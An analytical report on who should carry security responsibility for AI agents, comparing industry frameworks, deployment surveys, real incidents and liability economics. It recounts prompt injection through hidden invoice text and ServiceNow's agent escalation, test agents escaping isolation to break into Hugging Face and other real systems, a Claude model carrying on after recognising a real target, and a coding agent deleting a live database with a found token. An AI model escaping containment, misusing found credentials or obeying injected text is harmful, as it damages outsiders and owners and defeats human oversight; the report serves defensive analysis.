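The Biden administration's national cybersecurity strategy, from March 2023, argued that individuals, small businesses and local governments carried too much of the burden, and that the organisations best placed to reduce risk should carry more. It proposed a law that would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, but would protect companies that followed good development practices.

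Congress has not passed that law. The two officials who led CISA's secure-by-design work left the agency in April 2025. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled his predecessor's plan to make federal software suppliers submit evidence of secure development. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew an older requirement for a signed attestation and let each agency decide what to ask for. The administration's March 2026 cyber strategy puts more weight on reducing the burden of regulation. The doctrine therefore remains mainly advice in the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gave similar advice when they recommended fail-safe defaults for agents.

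### Four frameworks for agents

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is the longest of the agent frameworks. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies founded in 2024. CoSAI's governing board approved it in May. It has five layers: the business that uses the AI, its information, the application, the platform and the model. It divides the work on those layers among eight roles, including the model provider, the agent platform, the application developer and the organisation's own governance staff. Its central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party.

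CoSAI illustrates this with a chatbot that reveals customers' personal details after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud platform is responsible for protections such as isolating its customers' processes from one another. The application developer is responsible for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot from reaching the personal details, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could access.

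The framework also grades agents from level 0, which only supplies information, to level 5, which makes decisions across several domains that people review afterwards. When the bank's agent drafted payments for a person to release, it was at about level 2, where the application developer is accountable for its behaviour. Now that it releases payments itself and passes only the exceptions to a person, it is at about level 4. At that level, the agent platform shares accountability with the application developer, while the bank is still accountable for the boundaries and the escalation rules. If the bank assembled the agent on someone else's platform, it is also the application developer and has that share of the accountability too.

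This breaks the rule of one accountable party, and does so for the agents with the most freedom. The framework's summary table has a similar fault. For a customer renting bare infrastructure, it marks every layer as both fully the customer's responsibility and managed by the provider, though under the table's key a layer cannot be both.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, published its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* in June 2026. The Alliance already had a catalogue that divides 247 control objectives for AI systems among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and customer. The new model maps those assignments onto a ten-layer architecture for agents and identifies the gaps that agents create. It also traces accountability when one agent delegates to another.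 The chain ends with the "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. In the invoice case, the owner would presumably be the bank.

The Frontier Model Forum's June brief divides the work more loosely, among developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), third parties and users. Its layers are the model, the guardrails around it, the harness and the tools. Unusually, the brief gives third parties a role, because a merchant or website may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do.

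Anthropic (2026) set out its own division of the work in March, in a response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards institute. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, count more than 80 substantive comments on that request. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found that commenters widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

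Anthropic describes four layers: the model, its tools, the harness and the execution environment. It points out that most security testing looks at the model, although the harness and the environment determine how much damage a fooled model can do. It recommends that customers ask about that damage as well as whether someone can fool the model.

### The same four controls

The table compares three of the frameworks on isolation, permissions, approval and logging. The Cloud Security Alliance splits the work of building these controls among its five roles but holds the Agent Owner accountable in all four areas.

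| Control | CoSAI | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agent platform supplies sandboxing; cloud platform supplies secure containers | Deployers sandbox the agent | Deployers sandbox the agent, more strictly the more it can reach |
| Permissions | Agent platform builds the permission system; application developer sets access boundaries; organisation sets business rules | Deployers apply least privilege; users grant and revoke access | Deployers apply least privilege, though tool protocols support narrow access unevenly |
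| Approval | Application developer builds the override; organisation writes the policy and trains staff | Users confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions | Developers build plan review and models that ask when unsure; people set direction and intervene |
| Logging | Application developer and agent platform supply records of the agent's actions; organisation sets retention rules | Deployers keep audit logs "where appropriate" | Deployers keep audit logs; the harness is the natural place to record |

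All of these frameworks call for hard limits outside the model, and those from CoSAI, the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic leave the enterprise some decisions about what an agent may access. They conflict most clearly over who should isolate the agent. CoSAI assigns sandboxing to the agent platform, while the Forum and Anthropic assign it to deployers.

The seriousness of that conflict depends on who counts as a deployer. The Frontier Model Forum defines deployers as those who serve an agent to users, and users as those who acquire it. Under these definitions, a bank that buys a finished payment agent would be a user, and the company that sold it would have to do the sandboxing. Anthropic does not define the term, and recommends the same practices to organisations that build their own agent workflows, which could well include the bank. Most laws would call the bank a deployer. A vendor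 and a bank could therefore agree that "deployers should sandbox the agent" while each expects the other to do it.

The frameworks disagree more fundamentally about accountability. CoSAI moves part of the accountability for an agent's behaviour towards the vendor as the agent gets more freedom, while the Cloud Security Alliance keeps ultimate accountability with the owner however free the agent is. Holding the vendor accountable for how the product behaves and the owner for the decision to use it would partly reconcile the two positions. That would not help much after an £8,400 loss, because the bank would cite the CoSAI document and the vendor would cite the Cloud Security Alliance's.

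CoSAI and Anthropic differ on what should trigger a human check. CoSAI sets out five tiers of intervention, each with a triggering event and most with a named person in charge. A safety violation, for instance, brings a halt within seconds, on the authority of an incident commander. Anthropic relies more on the model to stop when it should. By its own figures, Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. It concludes that developers should make agents easy to follow and interrupt instead of adding more permission prompts.

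That is a reasonable lesson from people who watch a coding agent at work, but it applies poorly to the bank, where usually nobody is watching. If a model treats the hidden text in an invoice as genuine, it may register no uncertainty and so not stop for clarification. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always stop at the right moments, and it keeps approval of individual actions as a backstop.

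### Work that nobody has

CoSAI, the Forum and Anthropic leave several tasks unassigned. The most important is deciding how the product is configured when it ships. CoSAI has the agent platform build a permission system and the application developer configure it, but a platform could do its part and still ship the system with every permission granted. Snowflake's customers were in a similar position. Anthropic asks NIST to describe what secure by default would look like for people who make tools for agents, but does not propose the same for the agents themselves.

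The frameworks also don't clearly assign anyone to test the assembled agent. CoSAI lists adversarial testing among the tasks for controlling tool access, but it is the only task on the list with no party named. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI requires a kill-switch test every month or after each deployment. That test would show that the bank can stop the agent, but not that the agent still handles invoices properly after the developer replaces the model.

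The three documents offer even less to people outside the contract. None makes anyone responsible for warning or compensating the supplier whose payment went astray. CoSAI explicitly leaves the consequences of failure to law, contracts and governance policy.

Anthropic describes harder cases, in which nothing malfunctions. In one, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes everything that fits either. In another, an agent without access to the personnel system works out salaries from budgets and offer letters it is allowed to read. Anthropic says existing NIST guidance has no category for such cases and asks for shared terms to describe them. CoSAI's scheme would make somebody accountable for the agent's behaviour, but that person would struggle to say which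 control had failed.

The frameworks also assume that each party can do its share. CoSAI's plan for adopting its framework has a 30-day assessment, a 90-day implementation phase and a year of further work. CoSAI also proposes a committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers. A firm with three IT staff would not have enough people to fill it.

### What 272 experts said

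The frameworks come mostly from industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a different set of opinions, from a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds.

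The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For every risk, they scored how responsible seven types of actor were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). They also scored how vulnerable each actor was.

| Actor | Responsibility | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Median 4–5 on nearly all risks | Typically 3–4 |
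| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Median 4–5 on most risks | Not summarised in the text |
| Deployers | "Moderate to high" on many risks | Not summarised in the text |
| People affected by AI decisions | Median 2–3 on most risks | Median 4–5 on nearly all risks |

The results for users and infrastructure providers are less clear. Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility as at most moderate in one place and as moderate to high for many risks in another. They also describe infrastructure providers' responsibility both as comparatively low and as moderate to high. Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale and weakest for the middle scores, where deployers often fall.

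The experts' comments explain some of the disagreement. One compared AI developers to knife makers, who would sell only blunt knives if they had to answer for every stabbing. Another argued that many specialist developers turn on the bias checks that come with their cloud platform and trust them to work, which gives the platform a high level of responsibility. The second comment describes the Snowflake problem from the customer's side, since people tend to use what the supplier gives them.

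The study is limited evidence about controls on agents, because its 24 risks range from weapons to unemployment and the experts did not rate such controls. Saeri and colleagues argue that a deployer often acts too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms. That is plausible for a model that can help to build a weapon, but plainly wrong for the false invoice, which the bank could have stopped by comparing two account numbers.

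The study's definition of responsibility also combines an actor's ability to address a risk, its obligation to do so and its part in causing the harm. A developer could score 5 because it caused the problem or because it could fix it, and these two reasons lead to different policies. The panel may lean towards people who worry about AI, because many experts volunteered or were recommended by colleagues. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study, and banks deploy a lot of AI and might prefer developers to carry the responsibility. The researchers say the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the results.

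### Vendors writing their own duties

An obvious objection to the agent frameworks is that the companies with the most to lose helped to write them, and the texts offer some evidence for it. Anthropic's submission lists five practices for deployers: sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring for unusual behaviour, checking inputs and outputs, and keeping audit logs. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped to found, published the same five in the same order and in nearly the same words. The main change was to add "where appropriate" before the audit logs. The two documents should therefore count as one opinion on deployer practices.

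The submission also assigns the work unevenly. It says that model developers "have work to do" on resisting attacks, but gives deployers a list of specific practices. That list includes sandboxing and narrow access, yet by Anthropic's own analysis, the harness and the execution environment determine how bad a failure gets. The submission opposes prescriptive technical mandates and calls market incentives "broadly aligned" with better security. The Snowflake history better fits its later statement that the incentives around agent tools currently reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly", and that some configurations grant far more access than a task needs.

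The objection that vendors write frameworks to protect themselves can be overstated. Anthropic sells finished agents as well as models, and describes how it builds plan review, tool permissions and limits on the environment into its own products. It first released its browser agent to about a thousand subscribers and added safeguards before letting more people use it. CoSAI has many vendor members, but its framework makes agent platforms supply sandboxing and share accountability for the most autonomous agents. This suggests that the group was not trying only to protect vendors.

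Defenders of the frameworks reply that nobody can enforce a duty until people agree on whose duty it is. CoSAI makes a version of this argument, saying that contracts should refer to its division of work and then add the remedies. Some of its requirements are specific enough for a vendor or a bank to fail them visibly, for example by having no record of last month's kill-switch test. A requirement such as "Maintain audit logs where appropriate" gives a buyer or a regulator almost nothing to check.

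The reply is right that the work needs to be divided, but that doesn't mean vendors should draft the division. Snowflake and its customers had a clear division, and it didn't require Snowflake to turn on a protection it already had. Such an agreement can make things worse, because a supplier that has done everything on its list can honestly say it has met its responsibilities. Snowflake's customers were missing a statement of which protections are on at delivery and who has to act to turn them off, so the bank should check any framework a vendor offers for one.

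## What has been built so far, and what the failures show

Companies are deploying agents before the frameworks have settled. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Among respondents from companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22%, and roughly four in ten respondents said their organisation did not use agents.

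Respondents decided for themselves what counted as scaling, and scaling in one department was enough. Agents are most common in IT, but only about 12% of all respondents reported scaling them there. Companies that scale agents therefore seem to do so in a few departments at a time. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so its findings call for some caution, though the survey also found that the share of respondents seeing any effect on profit has stayed at 37%.

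At large companies, 31% of respondents said they were scaling agents that write software. These agents need access to code, and passwords and keys are often stored near it. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the same thing with coding agents. If the product a company builds is an agent, the company also has to build the controls for it.

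### What vendors document

The AI Agent Index is a research project that records what the makers of widely used agents say publicly about their products. For the 2025 edition, which the project's website presents as current, Staufer, Feng and colleagues filled in 45 fields of information on each of 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025 (*The 2025 AI Agent Index*). They published a revised version in June 2026.

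| What the public documents show | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A sandbox or virtual machine isolates the agent | 9 |
| Users can pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| The agent runs autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond the model inside it | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |

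The nine isolated agents are mostly tools for software developers and agents that operate a web browser. Thirteen of the 30 agents are enterprise products, and seven of those describe guardrails that the customer can set up but no sandboxing or containment. Enterprise products also disclose the least about safety, with no public information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat agents. Yet several enterprise products, once deployed, start work whenever an email arrives or a record changes, and complete the task without human involvement.

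HubSpot's Breeze lets a company assemble agents from templates. It requires approval of an agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Tool permissions and user roles limit what an agent can do, and most of its actions stay inside the customer's own databases, which reduces the harm to outsiders. HubSpot has had a security firm try to break in, but has not published the method or the results. Staufer and colleagues conclude that "agent-specific guardrails become the user's responsibility".

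Breeze is also one of the four agents with no documented way to stop them. Some other enterprise platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. A bank manager using one of these platforms might well hesitate to stop an agent that was paying false invoices, because doing so would also halt the bank's customer-service agents.

All of this is based on documents, and the products themselves may be better. The researchers ran no experiments on the agents, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries but commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents. A vendor may have a good sandbox it has never described publicly, or may have added one since December. The Index also leaves out agents built for one field, so an invoice agent inside an accounting package would not appear in it.

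Still, a customer choosing between products relies mostly on the same documents. Leon Staufer, who led the study, says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers report on the safety of the language model but say little or nothing about the agent built on top of it.

In a second, harsher assessment, researchers scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on how easily someone could attack them, how much damage they could then do and how well they were defended. Only 11% passed, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026). The article calls the researchers independent, but their report, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, appears on the website of Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI. According to the report, sandboxing cuts an agent's remaining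 risk by a factor of about 2.6, and isolation in a container or in the cloud cuts it by a factor of about 6. Isolation plausibly helps a lot, but these figures probably come from the scoring method and not from counted incidents, so they deserve little weight.

### What enterprises say they have

Almost all the evidence about enterprises that deploy agents comes from surveys, and most of the sponsors sell a remedy. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports on a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which is behind a security standard for agents. According to the briefing, 80% of organisations surveyed had seen risky behaviour from agents, such as unauthorised access to systems, and only 21% of executives had complete visibility into what their agents could access and do. The article gives no sample size or sponsor for either figure.

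The 80% figure probably comes from a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals that Dimensional Research carried out for SailPoint, which sells software for managing logins and permissions. Only about half of the companies in that survey could track and audit the data their agents used.

Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data, surveyed 225 security, IT and risk leaders for its forecast of risks in 2026. About six in ten of their organisations had some form of human oversight. But 63% could not restrict an agent to its intended purpose, 60% could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent, and 55% could not isolate their AI systems from the rest of the network.

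The AIUC-1 briefing also cites an EY survey in which 64% of companies with turnover above $1 billion had lost more than $1 million to AI failures. EY sells advice on managing such risks, and its category of "AI failures" covers far more than failures of agents.

These sponsors all benefit if readers are alarmed, and respondents may count attempts that a control blocked as "risky behaviour". The gap between oversight and containment in the Kiteworks survey is more informative than any single percentage. Like the Index, it suggests that companies more often ask a person to watch an agent than confine the agent. A company can appoint an approver in an afternoon, but isolating an agent may take months and require features that the product lacks.

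The surveys don't record why a control is missing. If 60% of companies cannot shut down an agent quickly, some may have neglected to set up a way to do it, and others may have bought a product that lacks a proper one. The first group would need to do more themselves, and the second would need a better product. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of 1Password, told Help Net Security that sandboxing, narrow short-lived credentials, enforced rules and full logs "should not require custom engineering" by the customer. She may be right, but 1Password has a commercial interest in the question because it sells tools for handling credentials.

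It is also unclear how much the controls reduce harm in practice. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads an AI research lab at Stanford, said that no large long-term study has compared incident rates at organisations that have specific technical controls with those that have only general governance rules. Koyejo co-founded a company that sells AI security, so this admission doesn't help his business. The tests of FIDES, Progent and similar designs had control groups but used simulated tasks.

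### The laboratories' own boundaries

The best-documented containment failures of 2026 happened at the companies that develop the models, during testing or training with safeguards reduced. They are therefore direct evidence of how well vendors contain their own agents, but only indirect evidence about agents in customers' systems.

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it ran the test without the safeguards it uses in released products, to see the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but they obtained it, looked outside for answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They also used accounts on four other services.

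The network isolation around OpenAI's test machines, which OpenAI ran itself, was the first boundary to fail. Monitoring should have been the second boundary, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the system the company now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

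OpenAI also had several warning signs that it missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service, but the people leading the response didn't realise what the agents had been doing. They repaired the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July.

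This complicates the case for architectural controls, which are effective only if they work as designed. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but the agents still found previously unknown flaws in the software around it. A gateway built by a firm's three IT staff would probably not stop agents like these. It would rarely need to, because an invoice agent has not been instructed to break into anything.

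The incident also makes model-level safeguards look more useful. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the released ChatGPT. OpenAI measured this itself, on the same kind of test, and customers connect their agents to very different systems. But if the figure is roughly right, vendors should keep these safeguards on even when agents run in a good sandbox, so that fewer agents try to escape.

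The outsiders' own defences also mattered. The National Law Review commentary discusses what appears to be another part of the same incident, in which an agent entered a customer's account on a hosting platform. The platform was reportedly sound, and the weakness was in code the customer had left exposed. The customer could have prevented the intrusion, though it had no reason to expect an attack from somebody else's safety test.

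Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risks, for an outside analysis, and they published 91 pages. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the warnings in May and June, and the following week, when the agents attacked OpenAI's own network. OpenAI described those periods itself, so it wasn't hiding them, but it chose which part of its conduct outsiders would check.

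METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigations should establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A bank deciding whether to trust a vendor's sandbox would want similar information.

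### A misunderstanding between a laboratory and its supplier

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. The test environment belonged to Irregular, a company Anthropic uses for security evaluations. The two companies had misunderstood each other about internet access, and the test machines had a live connection that neither knew about.

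Anthropic was the customer and Irregular the supplier. Both are experts in AI security, but they still had the kind of misunderstanding that the frameworks' loose use of "deployer" makes likely. Anthropic says either company could have caught the problem by reviewing the records more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

The incident also shows that telling an agent it has no access to something does not prevent access. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but nothing enforced this. The instruction arguably made matters worse, because the models mistook real companies' computers for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but carried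 on. A newer internal model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, although it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to released products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Nobody outside the company had verified that claim when the post was published, though Anthropic was discussing a review with METR.

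Anthropic also published the total number of test runs it reviewed, which is unusual. Among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, it found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A customer can infer little about its own agents from this rate, because the models were instructed to attack a system, which would raise the rate, and most of the tests had no open connection to exploit, which would lower it.

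No such figure exists for agents at work in companies, because nobody counts the tasks they complete correctly, such as paying invoices. Failures become known when a company chooses to disclose them, a victim notices or an angry customer posts about them online. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its post had not noticed the intrusions, so the published cases are surely fewer than the real ones. They can't show whether agents fail more often than the employees or older software they replace.

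### A default that worked as intended

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to run IT support and other internal work, and its agents are among the 30 in the Index. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported a weakness in how those agents cooperate. An ordinary user could plant text in a record that caused an agent reading it later to enlist a more powerful agent on the same team. The second agent might then read or change records the user was not allowed to access.

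The failure occurred at the boundary between agents with different powers. ServiceNow had set that boundary through its product's default settings, which put agents on the same team and let them find one another. When AppOmni reported the problem, ServiceNow replied that the system was behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation to make this clearer.

The reply has some merit. A customer may buy a team of agents so that they can pass work to each other, and turning that off would break the product for some users. Customers could also protect themselves by putting agents with different duties on separate teams and requiring a person to approve the powerful agents' actions. But as with Snowflake, they had to know that the risk existed, and few had any reason to look for it before AppOmni's report.

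ServiceNow could have kept the feature but changed its default setting. Agents that only read data could find each other by default, while an agent that edits records or sends email would stay hidden until an administrator added it to a team. AppOmni has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells software that checks for such risky settings, but ServiceNow agreed that the product worked as AppOmni described.

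### The deleted database

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a cloud storage volume, hosted by Railway, that held PocketOS's live database.

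The agent needed a token, a string of characters that software uses as a password, and found one in an unrelated part of the company's files. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says the company created the token only to add and remove web domains. He says Railway didn't warn that the token could also delete live data, and that PocketOS would never have stored it there if it had known.

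One request then deleted the database and its backups. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. It had also been encouraging customers to use coding agents. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

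At least four companies could have prevented this. Railway could have offered tokens that work only for domains, required confirmation for deletions, or stored the backups elsewhere. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it and stored a copy of its data with another provider. Cursor could have made its agent stop before any destructive step, and Anthropic could have trained the model to be more cautious with a credential it happened to find.

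Railway, which had supplied neither the agent nor the model, controlled the permission that mattered most. Even a contract that divided every security task perfectly between PocketOS and Cursor could leave that permission uncovered. Coding agents in particular can access whatever the company's developers can, so their safety depends on the default settings of dozens of suppliers that may never have considered agents.

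Most of this account comes from Crane, a customer with good reason to blame his suppliers. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (2026) adds that some of the details came from the chatbot's own explanation, which is weak evidence. It also says the data was eventually recovered.

### One email and four chances to prevent the harm

In the three incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and PocketOS, outsiders have to work out who could have done what from the companies' own statements. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up their own agents and published the conversations. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a computer's command line. Each agent had a human owner, who set it up and could change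 its permissions. The other people who talked to it had no authority over it.

In the first case, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret that had reached it by email, and then to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its entire email client without reliably checking that the secret was gone. The owner lost a working mailbox over a request he had not made, and the person who made it did not get a confirmed deletion.

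The model's provider could have trained it to check with the owner before disabling anything important. OpenClaw's developers could have built in a rule that only the owner may authorise changes to the agent's tools. The owner could have withheld access to the email set-up, but the researchers had given the agents unrestricted command-line access and even let them rewrite their own instructions. Or the owner could have provided a tool for deleting a single message, since the agent took the drastic step of changing the email set-up when it had no such tool.

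Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, away from anybody's personal files. This isolation kept the damage small but did not protect the mailbox. The agent needed the mailbox for its work, so the mailbox was inside the boundary, like the payment system in the bank's case.

The study shows that such failures can happen but gives little evidence of how often. The researchers were trying to cause them, the agents had far wider permissions than a careful company would grant, and one successful attempt was enough for a case study. Shapira and colleagues also report failed attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help fake the sender of an email.

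The table sorts the five failures by the boundary that gave way and the party that ran it.

| Failure | Boundary that failed | Who ran it | Who else could have prevented or limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests | Network isolation, with monitoring off | OpenAI | Hugging Face and other outsiders, in part, through their own security |
| Anthropic's tests | Network isolation | Irregular, on Anthropic's behalf | Anthropic, by checking the connection; the outsiders, in part |
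| ServiceNow's agents | Separation between weak and powerful agents | ServiceNow set the default | Customers, by changing it |
| PocketOS's database | Scope of the token and protection against deletion | Railway | PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic |
| The disabled mailbox | Permission to change the agent's own tools | The owner | OpenClaw's developers and the model's provider |

In the two laboratory cases, the outsiders didn't know the tests were happening, so they could do little except improve their general security. Whoever ran the test had nearly all the relevant knowledge and control. In the other three cases, the supplier and the customer could each have prevented the harm alone, and each could have assumed that the other had done so.

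## The economics of placing the burden

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. When either of two parties could have prevented an accident, the loss should therefore usually fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

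The lowest total of care costs and expected accident losses rarely means the fewest accidents. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of an accident that costs 100 and happens 15% of the time if nobody takes care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is better, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

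Under the established test for negligence, named after the judge Learned Hand, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. Courts may find this comparison difficult. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposes that the court instead ask only which party was better placed to make the comparison and act on it, and assign the loss to that party. This approach is attractive for cases involving AI agents because few judges know what controls such as a tool gateway cost.

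But this test picks one party, and agents often need controls from both the vendor and the deployer. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compares legal rules by the incentives they create, including for accidents that both injurer and victim can make less likely. He separates how careful people are from how much they do, since a driver can drive more carefully or drive less. The usual rules can lead both injurer and victim to take proper care. But Shavell proves that no rule based on care and harm also leads both to choose the right amount of activity, because that would require each to bear the whole loss.

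Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that it may not matter whom the law holds liable. If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops and a fence costs less than the crops, the two will agree to build the fence whoever is liable, and the law decides only who pays for it. This requires that they can bargain at little cost and that both know what they are bargaining about.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows what can happen when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers don't. Buyers who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the average gets worse. In Shavell's example about safety, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals if diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but not how clean each kitchen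 is.

### A thousand enterprises and one vendor

In an example with invented numbers, a thousand enterprises use the same payment agent, and each expects the agent's mistakes to cause $100,000 of harm a year. For a total of $5 million a year, the vendor can build a control, such as a tool gateway inside the product, that cuts the harm to $40,000 per enterprise. Each enterprise would spend $70,000 a year to build an equivalent control itself.

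Each enterprise can also spend $10,000 a year on its own control, such as a check in its payment system that limits which accounts the agent may pay. Alone, this control cuts the harm to $70,000. If the vendor's control is also in place, the harm falls to $20,000.

| Controls | Prevention, $ million | Remaining harm, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Enterprise control | 10 | 70 | 80 |
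| Vendor control | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Both | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Each enterprise builds the vendor's control itself | 70 | 40 | 110 |

If only one party could act, it should be the vendor, which spends $5,000 per customer to prevent $60,000 of harm. But relying on the vendor alone wastes $10 million a year, because the enterprise control would prevent another $20,000 of harm for $10,000. The cheapest cost avoider should act first, and the other party should often act too.

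Enterprises can't sensibly replace the vendor here because each would spend $70,000 to prevent $60,000 of harm, as the last row shows.

### Who pays and what gets built

If the vendor has to pay for all the harm, it builds its control, because spending $5 million saves it $60 million. The enterprises don't build theirs, because it would cost them $10,000 and save them nothing. The control and the remaining harm cost $45 million in total.

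Coase would expect the two sides to bargain for a better outcome. The vendor could offer a $15,000 discount to every enterprise that adds its own control. For each discount, the enterprise and the vendor would gain $5,000 each, and the total cost would fall to $35 million. But the vendor would need to check that the control is running, inside payment systems it cannot see. If checking costs more than $10,000 per customer, it exceeds the combined gain.

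If the enterprises bear all the harm instead, the result depends on whether they can verify that the vendor's control works. If they can, an enterprise that has its own control would pay up to $50,000 to add the vendor's. The vendor can supply it for $5,000 per customer, so both controls get built. If they can't, they won't pay extra for the vendor's control and the vendor has no reason to build it. The enterprises then add only their own, and the total is $80 million. Enterprises that buy agents today are probably closer to the second case, because vendors of enterprise agents publish so little about safety.

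With several vendors, the problem resembles Akerlof's used-car market. If half the vendors have the control and buyers can't tell which, buyers expect $45,000 of harm from any of them and offer every vendor the same price. The vendors with the control spend $5 million more than the others but are paid no more, so they stop building it. Buyers then correctly expect $70,000 of harm. As one solution, Shavell mentions that buyers who know they can't judge the risk may insist on a guarantee from the seller.

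Now suppose that outsiders bear 60% of the harm and recover nothing, while the enterprises bear the other 40% and can verify the vendor's control. The enterprises still pay for the vendor's control, because it saves each of them up to $24,000. Once that control is in place, an enterprise's own control would prevent $20,000 of harm but save the enterprise only $8,000. At a price of $10,000, no enterprise buys it, because each would be $2,000 worse off. Outsiders then lose $12,000 more per enterprise than if the enterprises had bought it.

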